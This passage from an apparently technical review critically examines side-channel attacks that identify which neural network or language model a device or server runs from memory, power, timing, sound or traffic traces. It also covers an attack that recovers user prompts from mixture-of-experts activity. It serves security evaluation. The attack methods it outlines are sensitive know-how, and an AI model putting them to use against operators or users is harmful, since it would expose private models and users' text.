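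*InferNet* tests whether a classifier trained on one framework works on another. A neural network trained on PyTorch profiles identified the exact architecture from TensorFlow profiles 9.3% of the time and the family 27.6% of the time. When it was trained on TensorFlow and tested on PyTorch, the figures were 11.2% and 29.4%. The neural network also failed when only the GPU changed, so these results may reflect the classifier as much as the frameworks. There is still reason to expect trouble with any classifier, because PyTorch normally works out the sequence of calculations as it runs, while the version of TensorFlow that Patwari and colleagues describe fixes the sequence in advance. They think this is why TensorFlow needed more memory.

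An operating system update raises the same issue. To check whether their attack still worked on iOS 26.4.2, Xu and colleagues recorded 4,800 new training traces on that version and then identified websites with 96.5% accuracy. This shows that the leak was still there after years of updates, but it does not show whether a classifier trained on iOS 16 would still have worked.

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes a good test of network conditions with a fixed classifier. The paper identifies language models from the time gaps between the tokens they send. The time each token takes depends on the model and the hardware, and the gaps are still visible in encrypted traffic.

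The researchers recorded about 3,000 seconds of traffic from each of ten commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and trained a classifier. They then tested it unchanged on new recordings.

| Test condition | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| A different day | 85% |
| A different network (trained in Qatar, tested in Sweden) | 74% |
| Through a VPN with an exit in Germany | 71% |

These are F1 scores, averaged over the models in proportion to how much data each one had, so they are not directly comparable with accuracies. Alhazbi and colleagues give no score for the original day and network, so the effect of changing the day is unknown. Changing the network lowered the score by about a further 11 points. GPT-4o mini's score fell most, while Mistral Small's hardly changed. When the classifier was wrong, it tended to pick another model from the same company. Traffic from Sweden may also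 have reached different servers, so the network may not have been the only thing that changed.

The scores are impressive given how much noise the internet adds. On the researchers' own lab computer, small open models produced a token every 3 to 10 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 1 millisecond or less. When the researchers fetched the same models' answers over the internet, the average gap between packets was 57 to 176 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of at least 100 milliseconds. A classifier trained on these raw timings memorized its training data and did poorly on other data. It began to work only when the researchers replaced the raw timings with 36 summary measures, such as how bursty the traffic was.

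Changing the hardware is a bigger problem for this method. Alhazbi and colleagues ran 16 small models on a GPU and then on a CPU, which was roughly ten times slower. The slowest model on the GPU took about 0.01 seconds per token, and the fastest on the CPU took about 0.02, so the choice of hardware affected the average time between tokens more than the choice among these models did. They did not test whether a classifier trained on one type of hardware works on the other. They argue that production hardware rarely changes and that an attacker can recalibrate when it does, which amounts to retraining.

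### Could the attacker identify the hardware first?

If retraining works well and transfer is doubtful, the obvious move is to identify the victim's hardware and train on it. Sometimes this takes no extra effort, as in the Jetson study, where the attacker can already run a monitoring tool on the victim's device. The tool reports the total memory and the load on each active processor core. A Nano has 4 GB and four cores. In their default modes, the NX has 8 GB and two active cores, and the TX2 has 8 GB and four. An attacker could therefore tell the three boards apart from the first line of output.

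Identifying the GPU is harder for an attacker who can only send prompts, but two recent studies show that a model's answers can reveal it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different GPUs use different orders. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Over billions of operations, such differences occasionally change a word in the model's reply.

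Wimbauer and colleagues sent carefully chosen prompts to 30 systems that combined three GPUs with different serving software. Some prompts were yes-or-no questions on which the model was nearly undecided. When the systems always chose the most likely next word, a classifier identified the GPU every time, using around 100 prompts. When the systems chose words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 78%, depending on the amount of randomness, compared with 33% by chance.

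This method also transfers poorly. When the amount of randomness on the victim's side differed from the amount in training, its accuracy at identifying the GPU type fell to between 34% and 42%, little better than guessing.

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can see the numerical scores the model gives to possible next words. Its method distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and software with 83.9% accuracy, where chance was 5.6%. The method could not distinguish cards with very similar arithmetic, such as the Quadro RTX 8000 and the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti in tests with image models. Those two cards have very different amounts of memory, so their side-channel traces could still differ, and the attacker would not know which card to train on.

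Both methods work best when the attacker already knows which model is running, which is a more basic problem for fingerprinting. Wimbauer and colleagues assume outright that the attacker knows the model and the operator's hidden instructions to it. They suggest that the attacker first identify the model from its answers, but an attacker who can do that does not need a side channel to identify it.

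Zhang and colleagues tested their method on language models that were missing from the training data. The task was to recognize which of four number formats the model used, so it did not test GPUs. Chance accuracy was 25%. Accuracy was lowest (22.7%) for Phi-3.5-mini, which had no close relative in the training set, and highest (60.3%) for Qwen2.5-7B, for which the training set included smaller Qwen models. Even this easier task seems to require knowing roughly what the model is.

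The methods could still help an attacker, for example when a server runs a public chatbot based on a known model alongside a private model the attacker wants to identify. The attacker could use the chatbot to learn the GPU type, then train a side-channel classifier for the private model on the same type of GPU. The studies did not test this two-step attack, and knowing the GPU type would not tell the attacker the power limits, cooling or software settings that also affect a trace.

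### How realistic the assumption is

Whether the known-hardware assumption is reasonable depends mainly on whether the attacker can get a machine like the victim's. It is reasonable for a product with published hardware, such as a camera built on a known Jetson board, because the attacker can buy the product, and it probably comes with the same software as the victim's. The remaining differences are the variation between units that Wu and colleagues describe and any settings the owner has changed. Researchers can easily check the effect of these differences by training on one unit and testing on another.

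A rented cloud instance is nearly as favorable, since the provider's catalog lists the GPU and anyone can rent the same type. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) attacked Google Cloud machines with eight V100 GPUs and a local server with eight older P100s. They measured traffic on NVLink, which carries data between NVIDIA GPUs.

An attacker needs to match the type of instance and the driver as well as the GPU. Each P100 has four NVLink connections and each V100 has six, and the two machines link their GPUs in different patterns. When the counters report each connection separately, they give four values for a P100 and six for a V100. An attacker who practiced on the local server would have to start again for the cloud. Access to the counters also depends on the driver, although a cloud customer can often install an older version that allows it.

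The assumption is hard to defend for attacks that read memory or power when the server is unknown. Wimbauer and colleagues consider it infeasible for an outsider to build reference copies of the systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run. Alhazbi and colleagues recorded their training data from the live services, so they didn't need to know the hardware. That works only if the attacker can select each candidate model by name on the same service and record it there, and only until the provider moves the model to different machines. If a company runs a private model on its own server, the attacker can't request known models from that server to train on and has no catalog that lists its hardware, so a classifier trained on other machines would have to work on that server.

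## Checking the single-model assumption

A side-channel reading usually covers a whole device or chip, so it reflects a single model only if nothing else of any size is running there. Many fingerprinting studies therefore assume that the device runs one model at a time and that no other program disturbs the trace. This single-model assumption can fail whenever the device starts another job, even if the hardware hasn't changed in years.

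### How a second program changes a trace

The monitoring tool that Patwari and colleagues used reports the total memory in use, not how much each program uses. If a model occupies 600 MB and another program occupies 100 MB, the tool reports 700 MB plus the operating system's share.

The two programs may also compete for the processor. The operating system then pauses one, runs the other, and switches back. Patwari and colleagues put the usual interval at 10 to 50 milliseconds. Their traces have a reading about every 1.6 milliseconds, so one interruption covers roughly 6 to 31 readings. Everything the model does afterwards happens later than it would have if the model were running alone. Programs on separate processor cores don't interrupt each other like this, but their memory use still adds up.

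*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes three ways that programs can share an NVIDIA GPU. The default, time-slicing, gives each program the whole chip in turn for a few milliseconds. The Multi-Process Service lets several programs run on the chip at once. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which the *Energon* attack assumes, keeps programs in separate parts of the chip.

Rescaling can make the damage worse. Stretching every trace to run from 0 to 1, as Patwari and colleagues do, removes background memory use that stays constant but not use that rises and falls. In the invented numbers below, a model's memory use climbs over six moments while a second program takes memory at moments 1, 3 and 5 and releases it at moments 2, 4 and 6.

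| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone (MB) | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Model alone, rescaled | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| With a constant 300 MB, rescaled | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| With 10 MB on and off, rescaled | 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.95 |
| With 100 MB on and off, rescaled | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
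| With 600 MB at moment 3 only, rescaled | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With the 100 MB swing, total memory ranges from 1,050 to 1,300 MB. At moment 4 the total is 1,150 MB, which scales to (1,150 − 1,050) ÷ (1,300 − 1,050) = 0.4 instead of 0.75, and the trace is now a zigzag rather than a staircase. In the last row, the second program is active at only one moment, but it sets the maximum for the whole trace and flattens the rest.

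The size of the swing matters only relative to the model's own changes. If the model's memory rose by 2,000 MB instead of 200 MB, the same 100 MB swing would move each rescaled reading by at most about 0.05.

### An encryption program beside the model

Patwari and colleagues tested this on the Jetson Nano. They kept the classifier they had trained on quiet traces and recorded new traces while a second program ran alongside the model. The program repeatedly encrypted and decrypted random data with AES, a standard encryption method, and they tested it with three amounts of data. Encryption is a sensible choice because a small device may well have to encrypt what it sends.

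| Background program | Accuracy on seen variants | Accuracy on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 87.2% |
| AES on 10 MB | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| AES on 50 MB | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| AES on 100 MB | 16.9% | 21.4% |

The smallest load, 10 MB, is only about 0.25% of the Nano's memory, but it raised the error rate on seen variants from 1% to 13.6%. At 100 MB the classifier did little better than the 12.5% accuracy expected from guessing. The test on unseen variants contained only five families in equal numbers, so a classifier that always named the same one of those five would reach 20% accuracy. That is probably why the last figure in the right-hand column is higher than the one next to it.

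The errors varied by model. With 10 MB in the background, ResNet and DenseNet were affected most. The researchers think the classifier mistook the larger ResNets for DenseNet or Inception and the smallest for ShuffleNet. With 50 MB, AlexNet and VGG were still recognizable. Both are large models, so their own memory changes may have been big enough to stand out, as in the 2,000 MB example above. The 42.6% average therefore understates the risk for VGG.

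The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from memory activity, because the encryption program also kept the processor busy and the classifier used processor load as well as memory. Running one background program that only moves data in memory and another that only computes would separate the two effects.

### Would such a load be realistic?

Patwari and colleagues argue that a program like the 100 MB one would slow the victim's model significantly, so the two are unlikely to run together. They say they included the case only for completeness.

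The program probably did slow the model down, but the paper gives no running times, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. Most of it would come from encrypting without a pause. 100 MB is about 2.4% of the Nano's memory, and a program that loaded and released that much every second or two could disturb the memory trace while doing little computing. The reply also doesn't rebut the 50 MB result. That case cut accuracy by more than half, and its effect on speed, according to the paper, fell between those of the other two cases.

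They later propose the same kind of disturbance as a defence, but warn that it may reduce performance. An owner who wants to hide a model might accept that. So the slowdown is some evidence about how often this noise will arise by accident, but much weaker evidence about whether an owner could add it on purpose.

They also reply that the attacker knows what quiet traces look like and may be able to recognize and discard noisy ones, but they did not test this. *ShadowScope* (2025), a system that uses side channels to check what a GPU is running, offers some support. It compares traces by a similarity score that allows for stretching in time, where 1 means identical. Traces of AlexNet running alone averaged 0.982. The score fell to 0.953 with up to three more copies of AlexNet running, and to 0.897 with a light program that adds lists of numbers.

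A background program can thus leave a measurable mark, at least on that channel. But 0.897 still counts as strong similarity, and the paper warns that it could cause more false alarms. An attacker who sets the threshold strictly enough to reject the bad traces will also discard some good ones. The light program also distorted the trace more than the copies of a neural network did, so how busy a background program is is not a reliable guide to how much it will distort the trace.

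Discarding affected traces works only if the attacker eventually records some without interference. Suppose a background job is active 80% of the time, in long stretches, and the attacker can spot every affected trace. One trace in five is then usable, so the attacker needs five recordings on average to get one answer, which may be a minor nuisance. In the Nano test, however, the encryption program ran constantly, so a perfect filter would have discarded every trace.

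If noise spoiled the recording of the loading phase, measuring again when there is less noise may not help, because a device can run for weeks without reloading the model.

A study that discards noisy traces should report how many it discarded. In the example above, the attacker could be 99% accurate on the traces they kept and still have no answer for 80 recordings out of 100.

### Training on noisy traces

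An attacker can also record training traces while other programs are running. Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how well this works. Their attack tried to identify which image model a victim was training by measuring the turns that a GPU gives to different programs. The attacker repeatedly times a small program that does almost nothing. If the GPU interrupts that program to let the victim's program run, the measured time includes the victim's turn. A series of these times forms a trace.

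On an RTX 4090 with no other load, the attack reached an F1 score of 95.75%. The researchers then ran one, two or three copies of a benchmark program in the background, both when they collected training traces and when they attacked.

| Copies during profiling | F1 with 1 copy during the attack | F1 with 2 copies | F1 with 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| 2 | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
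| 3 | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

The average was 85.87% when the profiling and attack conditions matched and 67.67% when they differed. Within this range, the amount of noise hardly mattered by itself, since the classifier trained and tested with three copies did slightly better than the one trained and tested with one copy. The drop came from the change in noise between profiling and attack. A classifier trained in quiet conditions might do worse still, but the study did not test one.

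Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker can look up the number of active processes and the GPU's overall load, and adapt to them. The attacker could then choose the classifier that fits those conditions. But the background in this experiment consisted of identical copies of one program, so the number of copies described it completely. Two unrelated background programs could produce the same count and load but a different pattern of turns. Another remedy would be to train a single classifier on all three conditions together, like the one trained on two phones. The paper reports no test of either remedy.

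### How *Energon* kept its accuracy

Chaudhuri and colleagues report almost the opposite of the Nano result. When they ran a language model and a matrix multiplication on the GPU at the same time, their classifier identified the model's family correctly 89.25% of the time on average, compared with 89% with no other workload. Accuracy fell only slightly with three and four processes. In a separate comparison of different concurrent workloads, a large matrix multiplication lowered family accuracy by 4%.

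The paper never states whether the classifier was trained on quiet traces or noisy ones, and the phrase "our classification model" could describe either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that power and temperature withstand noise better than memory does, though that may be true.

Two details hint that the classifier may have been retrained on noisy traces. The results under noise are given as a maximum and an average, like those from the quiet test, which used five different splits of the data. Accuracy that does not fall at all is also easier to explain if the training traces included the same matrix multiplication. Neither detail is conclusive, since five classifiers trained on quiet traces and tested on noisy ones would also have a maximum and an average. Until the researchers clarify whether they retrained, a reviewer should not compare the 89.25% with the 86.4% or 42.6% from the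 Nano, which certainly came from a fixed classifier.

The family score also doesn't reflect a drop in accuracy at identifying the exact model. In the quiet test, the researchers could tell the two Meta models apart, and the four T5 models apart, 100% of the time. With the matrix multiplication running, this fell to 92% for the Meta models and 87% for the T5 models. The paper describes the noisy results as close to the ideal ones, which is fair for the family but less so for the exact model.

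The paper describes running its noisy tests in a MIG environment, but the A40 appears not to support MIG, since it is missing from NVIDIA's list of compatible cards. The A40 belongs to the Ampere generation, which introduced MIG, but according to NVIDIA's *Ampere Architecture vGPU Types*, many Ampere boards support the feature while others can only be time-sliced. The paper does not describe how the researchers divided the card.

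The kind of sharing affects the power trace as well as access. Suppose, for illustration, that the model alone would draw 150 watts and its neighbour 250. If they take equal turns on the whole chip, average power is about 200 watts and the model takes about twice as long. The researchers took seven readings a second, so with 5-millisecond turns the programs would switch more than 20 times between readings, and the readings would mostly reflect the average of the two. In separate partitions, the model would run continuously on a smaller part of the chip while its neighbour also drew power. A classifier trained on one kind of sharing would need to be tested again on the other.

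### Neighbours that run the same model

A popular model may serve many people on one machine. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation for a different purpose, to learn what a user had typed and what the model had answered. The attacks targeted mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many small sub-networks, called experts, for each word fragment. The DeepSeek model in the main experiments uses 6 of 64 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and the selection depends on the text.

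Two of their side channels reveal which experts the model has just used. One detects which parts of the model are back in main memory on a CPU. The other detects which memory addresses a GPU has recently looked up. The researchers then added other users running the same model.

| Share of experts identified | No competing workload | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor channel | 99.2% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
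| GPU channel | 94.3% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 68.3% | 68.4% |

Accuracy stops falling after three of these workloads because, according to Ding and colleagues, the hardware could run only three at once. A fourth had to wait, so it added no interference. The plateau is specific to that machine, and accuracy might fall further on a larger server.

These percentages are not a proxy for model-identification accuracy. They also understate how much the attacker loses, because reconstructing each fragment of an answer requires identifying several experts correctly. If errors were independent, the chance of identifying all six experts in one layer would fall from about 95% to 30% on the processor channel (0.992⁶ and 0.818⁶) and from about 70% to 10% on the GPU channel.

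Neighbours running the same model could be harmless or even helpful to an attacker who only wants to identify that model, since every user's activity points to the same label. The attacker in *MoEcho* has the harder problem of separating one user's activity from the rest, so those neighbours add noise.

### "Mixed" workloads that never overlap

Some studies use words such as "mixed" or "noisy" for conditions where only one program is active. *HAWC-Leak* (Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies workloads from the power use of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. The labels were three cryptographic tasks, a small image network and an idle chip, and accuracy was 100% throughout, including on mixed traces.

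In those mixed traces, the chip held circuits for two of the cryptographic tasks, AES and elliptic-curve cryptography. One circuit worked while the other received a clock signal but computed nothing. The training data also included such traces. No mixed trace included the image network. Chowdhury and colleagues state in both the abstract and the conclusion that only one workload runs at a time. Their result shows that an idle circuit nearby doesn't hide an active one, but it isn't evidence about two workloads running together.

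The recording settings are a problem even for the simpler claim. The researchers recorded 130 samples for AES, 5,000 for the image network and 24,500 for the other tasks. They reduced each trace to summary measures, some of which, such as total energy, can depend on its length. The classifier may therefore have identified the workload partly from settings that the researchers chose because they already knew what it was. They themselves raise the possibility of overfitting.

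### Why some side channels are more sensitive

The biggest difference between channels is whether a reading can be tied to one program. A system-wide memory reading cannot, but one of the GPU channels in *MoEcho* uses a profiling tool that labels each piece of work with the process that launched it, so the attacker can ignore work from other processes. Ding and colleagues conclude that concurrent programs do not affect this channel, and they make a similar argument for a channel based on a processor core's private caches, which programs on other cores do not use. Both arguments are reasonable, but *MoEcho* reports no test under load for either channel. Readings tied to one program are also harder to get. Patwari and colleagues used system-wide readings partly because many systems hide per-process statistics from ordinary users.

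Where readings do combine, the way they combine depends on what is being measured. Memory use adds up until the device runs out, so an attacker who knew exactly how much memory the background programs were using could subtract it. Load percentages stop at 100, so if two programs would each use 60% of a GPU, the tool can't report 120%, and the peaks that might have distinguished the models disappear. Power also adds up, but only until the card reaches its limit, which was 300 watts on the A40.

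Temperature is also affected by earlier programs. Patwari and colleagues left it out because a program that had just finished could leave the chip warm and contaminate the next trace. For this channel, programs need to run one at a time with a gap between them, which Chaudhuri and colleagues provided by letting the GPU cool.

Some attacks require the attacker to run a second program alongside the victim. In *TEXAS*, a master's thesis from the Polytechnic University of Milan, Motta uses two small measuring programs and times how much each slows down as it competes with the victim for parts of the GPU. The two run one after the other so that they don't disturb each other. After retraining on each of three consumer GPUs, the attack identified the broad type of workload with F1 scores above 0.90. The classifier was trained with the measuring programs running, so their presence during the attack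 doesn't reduce its accuracy, but any other program running at the same time would add a disturbance that was absent from training.

This attack failed on interactive 3D graphics, whose pattern changed too much from frame to frame and from title to title for Motta to extract a stable fingerprint. The thesis treats graphics as a target and not as background noise, but such an unpredictable workload running alongside a model would presumably be hard to filter out or train for.

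### Where one model really runs alone

The assumption is most believable for a small device with one job, such as a camera that counts cars. Patwari and colleagues argue this, and the Nano's limited memory supports it. But a device with one job may still run several programs. The paper lists image processing, video encoding and encryption as possible background tasks, and a networked camera could plausibly do all three. Since even 10 MB of extra activity had a visible effect, a reviewer should ask for traces from a complete product running its normal software. If every unit runs the same background tasks, the attacker can buy one and train on it, and the assumption matters much less.

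The single-model assumption is harder to defend for phones and laptops, because people switch between apps and the system updates itself and synchronizes files. Even a quiet screen can occupy the GPU. When Kim and colleagues targeted the Chrome browser, the blinking text cursor on Google's home page produced a regular pattern in the trace. The assumption can still hold for some recordings, since an attacker may catch a long run of a large model while little else is happening. A test on such a device should report how often the assumption holds.

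On a shared GPU, the assumption conflicts with how the attacker gets access. The attacker can read the card because several customers use it, and any customer besides the victim may be running something. Cloud providers support such sharing as a standard option. NVIDIA offers time-sliced virtual GPUs on every card that its AI Enterprise software supports, and partitioned ones on cards with MIG. AWS recommends MIG when several customers share hardware for inference and each needs a guaranteed quality of service. It recommends time-slicing on machines without MIG, such as its g5 and g6 families. This documentation shows that sharing is available, but not how many customers choose it.

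Which attacks still work depends on how the card is shared. Kim and colleagues expect MIG to block their attack, because each partition schedules its own work and the attacker no longer sees the victim's turns. Motta expects MIG to weaken, and perhaps eliminate, the competition that *TEXAS* measures. Power and temperature sensors cover the whole card, so even with partitioning their readings combine the victim's activity with everyone else's.

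A server that runs one large model for many users only technically satisfies the assumption, because it processes requests in batches whose size changes with demand. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention that data-center GPUs typically run several batches at once, and simulated this with 100 continuous inferences per model. If those ran one after another, as the description suggests, the load was much steadier than real traffic. The step-by-step rise in power they saw for a single translation would blur if many translations overlapped at different stages. A convincing test would keep the model fixed and vary the number of simultaneous requests.

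Other servers put several models on the same GPUs. *Prism* (2025) describes a system that does this more cheaply by adjusting how much GPU memory each model gets, and it cites Aegaeon, a 2025 system from Alibaba that pools GPUs to serve many language models. Such work is evidence that operators have a reason to put more than one model on a card, but not of what share of servers do. On such a server, memory use may change because the serving software has moved memory between models, even though the victim's model is computing the same thing as before.

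A classifier that gives each trace a single family label also can't be fully right when two candidate models, such as a T5 model and a MarianMT model, share a card, however well it recognises each of them. The Nano and *Energon* tests didn't include this case. The neighbour was an encryption program, a matrix multiplication or an image model, none of which was among the candidate families, so each trace still had one right label.

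## Checking the known-family assumption

A closed-world study assumes that the victim's model belongs to a family on the attacker's list. Some researchers test this assumption by giving the classifier a trace from an "unknown" model, meaning one absent from the training data. The term covers cases of very different difficulty. For a classifier trained on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both ResNet-34 and a video encoder count as unknown.

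### Four levels of novelty

Suppose an attacker trains a classifier on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11. Whatever runs on the victim's machine then falls into one of four levels.

| Level | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seen variant | ResNet-50 | ResNet |
| Unseen variant of a known family | ResNet-34 | ResNet |
| Unknown family | EfficientNet-B0 | None of these |
| No AI model at all | A video encoder | None of these |

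The right answer for an unseen variant such as ResNet-34 is still on the classifier's list, and the classifier has to recognize what the variant shares with its relatives. If the program belongs to an unknown family or isn't an AI model, every answer on the list is wrong, so the classifier has to decline to choose one. These two abilities can conflict. A classifier that accepts anything roughly like a ResNet will do well on ResNet-34, but it will also accept an unrelated network with similar memory use. A good score on unseen variants is therefore not evidence that a classifier can reject unknown families or non-AI programs.

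Papers often don't clearly distinguish unseen models from unseen families. According to the abstract by Patwari and colleagues, their attack can place "an unknown DNN model" in the right category with 87.2% accuracy, but all of those models were unseen variants of families in the training data. The paper describes its scenario as closed-world and leaves an open-world test to future work, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily take the 87.2% for an open-world result.

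### Unseen variants on the Jetson boards

Patwari and colleagues kept eight models out of the training data: two each from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and one each from SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet. They recorded 100 traces per family. They left the other three families out of the test because no second variant was readily available, but the classifier could still misclassify a trace as one of them.

| Board | Seen variants, all readings | Unseen variants, all readings | Unseen variants, best combination |
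|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 99% | 87.2% | 89.8% (memory and processor load) |
| Xavier NX | 98.5% | 79.8% | 86.6% (memory and GPU load) |
| TX2 | 98.9% | 95.6% | 95.6% (all readings) |

The paper's introduction reports 86.6% for the NX, the best result from seven combinations of readings. The researchers singled it out after seeing all seven results, and the next best was 79.8%. A real attacker has to choose a combination before knowing which one works.

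An attacker could choose which readings to use by their accuracy on seen variants. On the NX, the attacker would have chosen the same combination, but it beat memory alone by only 0.3 percentage points, or about two traces if the test was as large as the Nano's. Memory alone scored 76.8% on unseen variants. On the TX2, the attacker would have chosen memory alone and scored 88.8% instead of 95.6%. The figures for all readings are the safest to quote because they require no such choice.

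The 500 traces come from only eight models. Each unseen VGG, ResNet or DenseNet accounts for 10 percentage points of the score, and the unseen SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet account for 20 each. The whole gap between the NX and the TX2 could therefore come from one or two models.

Most of the unseen models also fall between two training models in depth. The classifier trained on ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, then had to recognize ResNets with 34 and 101. VGG and DenseNet follow the same pattern. A variant deeper than any in the training data would probably be harder to recognize, but the study doesn't include one from these three families.

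Many of the errors involved DenseNet. When the classifier used memory and processor load on the Nano, its "DenseNet" labels were usually correct, but it missed many DenseNet models, mostly by labelling them Inception. On the TX2, ResNet was the only family with poor results.

In the same paper's test with small images and new output layers, the original classifier scored 82.4% on unseen variants and 71.7% on seen ones. The score on seen variants was lower because only that test included AlexNet, which the classifier always got wrong, not because unseen variants were easier.

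In the TensorFlow experiment, a retrained classifier scored 94.0% on unseen variants. The test contained two models, DenseNet201 and MobileNet, but the paper also lists DenseNet201 among the training models. This could be a typing error, but if it isn't, only MobileNet was new to the classifier.

### One training model per family

Other side channels give much worse results on unseen variants. In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) read the power sensors of a desktop GPU while it ran well-known image models. They trained on one core model per family and tested on its variants. In *Music to My Ears*, they did the same with a microphone near the GPU. They held out variants rather than whole families, though their name for this task, "architectural family identification", could suggest otherwise.

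A third study, *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2024), used a small device that plugs into a computer and measures tiny changes in the current at the port. The attacker again had data from one variant per family.

| Readings | Seen models | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPU power sensors | 82.8% | 42% |
| Sound, desktop GPU | 85.5% | 42.1% |
| Sound, Jetson Nano | 95% | 37% |
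| Current at the HDMI port | 94.3% | 76.5% |

The two figures for sound on the desktop GPU come from different sets of input images, so novelty may not explain the whole drop. Both Nano figures come from one repeated grayscale image, and the drop there is even larger.

The 42% accuracy in the power study probably makes the classifier look better than it is. Arefin and Serwadda compare it with 14%, the chance of guessing the right one of seven families. But 8 of the 32 test models are VGGs, so a classifier that always answered "VGG" would be right 25% of the time if each model appeared equally often. The list of test variants also appears to include the core models from the training data, such as ResNet-18 and VGG-11. If all seven core models were in the test and the classifier got 83% of them right, its accuracy on the new models would be only about 30%.

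The signals contain plenty of information. When the researchers trained on all the variants, the power classifier picked the exact variant out of 32 with 64% accuracy. The sound study covered 24 models in all, and its classifier named the exact variant with 85% accuracy on the Nano. On the same device, the sound classifier placed an unseen variant in the right family only 37% of the time. The classifiers had evidently learned to recognize individual models without learning what the members of a family have in common, a failure that high accuracy on seen variants can hide completely.

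It isn't clear why memory traces do so much better. The training data may have helped, since it included two or three variants of three of the Jetson families. But on the TX2, the only weak family was ResNet, which had the most training variants, while SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet did well with one each. The shape of a memory trace may instead be more consistent within a family than sound or power is. Training the memory classifier on a single variant per family would help settle the question.

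### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

A closed-world classifier can be confident even when no label fits. Most neural-network classifiers calculate confidence with a formula called softmax, which discards the information needed to notice the problem. The network first gives each label a raw score. Softmax then converts these scores into shares that add up to one:

confidence in label A = e^(score for A) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

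Confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the confidence unchanged. Raw scores of 12, 9 and 8 give the first label a confidence of 94%, and so do scores of 2, −1 and −2. If the higher scores came from a typical ResNet and the lower ones from a program that resembles nothing in the training data, confidence would not distinguish them.

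A more unusual trace can even increase confidence. If a reading twice as strong as usual doubles all the raw scores, then scores of 2, −1 and −2 become 4, −2 and −4, and confidence rises from 94% to 99.7%.

A random forest, the type of classifier that Patwari and colleagues used, works differently but has the same weakness. It combines the votes of many decision trees, and the vote shares also add up to one. None of these classifiers learns from closed-world training to report uncertainty about unfamiliar traces, because every training trace has a correct label on the list.

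### Three tests with an "unknown" answer

In *FLINT*, Shuvo and colleagues measured how badly a classifier can perform when the known-family assumption fails. Using five-minute recordings of 5G scheduling data, their classifier had reached a macro F1 score of 0.930 on three very broad known families: convolutional networks, recurrent networks (an older design for sequences) and transformers. For the open-world test, they treated any recording below a confidence threshold as unknown, and set the threshold to keep about 90% of recordings from the known families.

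The classifier rejected only 11.1% of the unknown recordings and assigned the other 88.9% to known families. The threshold was also meant to discard about 10% of the known recordings, so it worked little better than discarding one recording in ten at random.

F1 on the known families was still 0.909 in this test. That score covers only recordings from known families that passed the threshold, so it would have been the same even if the classifier had accepted every unknown recording.

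The 88.9% may overstate the failure, though. The unknown recordings included both unseen model variants and traffic unrelated to the training of shared models. If one of those variants was a new convolutional network and the classifier labeled it a convolutional network, the family was right, but the test counts this as a false acceptance. The paper doesn't report results for the two groups separately, so readers can't tell how much of the 88.9% comes from such cases.

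An earlier system from the same group seems to do far better. *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues) identifies convolutional and recurrent networks from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, and reports F1 scores above 98% in the closed world and "up to 91%" in the open world. The system has one detector for each family, which gives a yes-or-no result. If both results are no, the traffic counts as unknown.

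| Detector | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Closed world | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Convolutional | Open world | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| Recurrent | Closed world | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.980 |
| Recurrent | Open world | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.880 |

So the "up to 91%" figure is the better of two results. As one would expect, the convolutional detector still found every convolutional network but raised more false alarms.

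The drop in recall for recurrent networks is strange, because that recall depends only on recordings of recurrent networks, and adding other architectures to the test can't lower it. The "previously unseen architectures", which the paper doesn't name, may have included new recurrent variants, in which case this was partly a test of unseen variants. The test may also have been small, since the standard deviation of that recall was 0.163.

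*FLARE* also offers a possible exception to Cai and colleagues' argument, made for websites, that the attack that does better in a closed world also does better in an open one. The system combines summary statistics of the traffic with details of individual packets. One version of this combination scored higher than the summary statistics alone on both closed-world tasks, with F1 scores of 0.992 against 0.971 and 0.980 against 0.946. It scored lower on both tasks in the open world, with 0.909 against 0.929 and 0.879 against 0.917. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to check the ranking again in an open world.

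Arefin and Serwadda included an unknown class in their study of HDMI and USB ports. They set a confidence threshold of 0.5 and added "unknown power leakage data", but they don't say where this data came from. The same computer had rendered videos and multiplied matrices for other parts of the study, and either task would have made a clear test of non-AI work.

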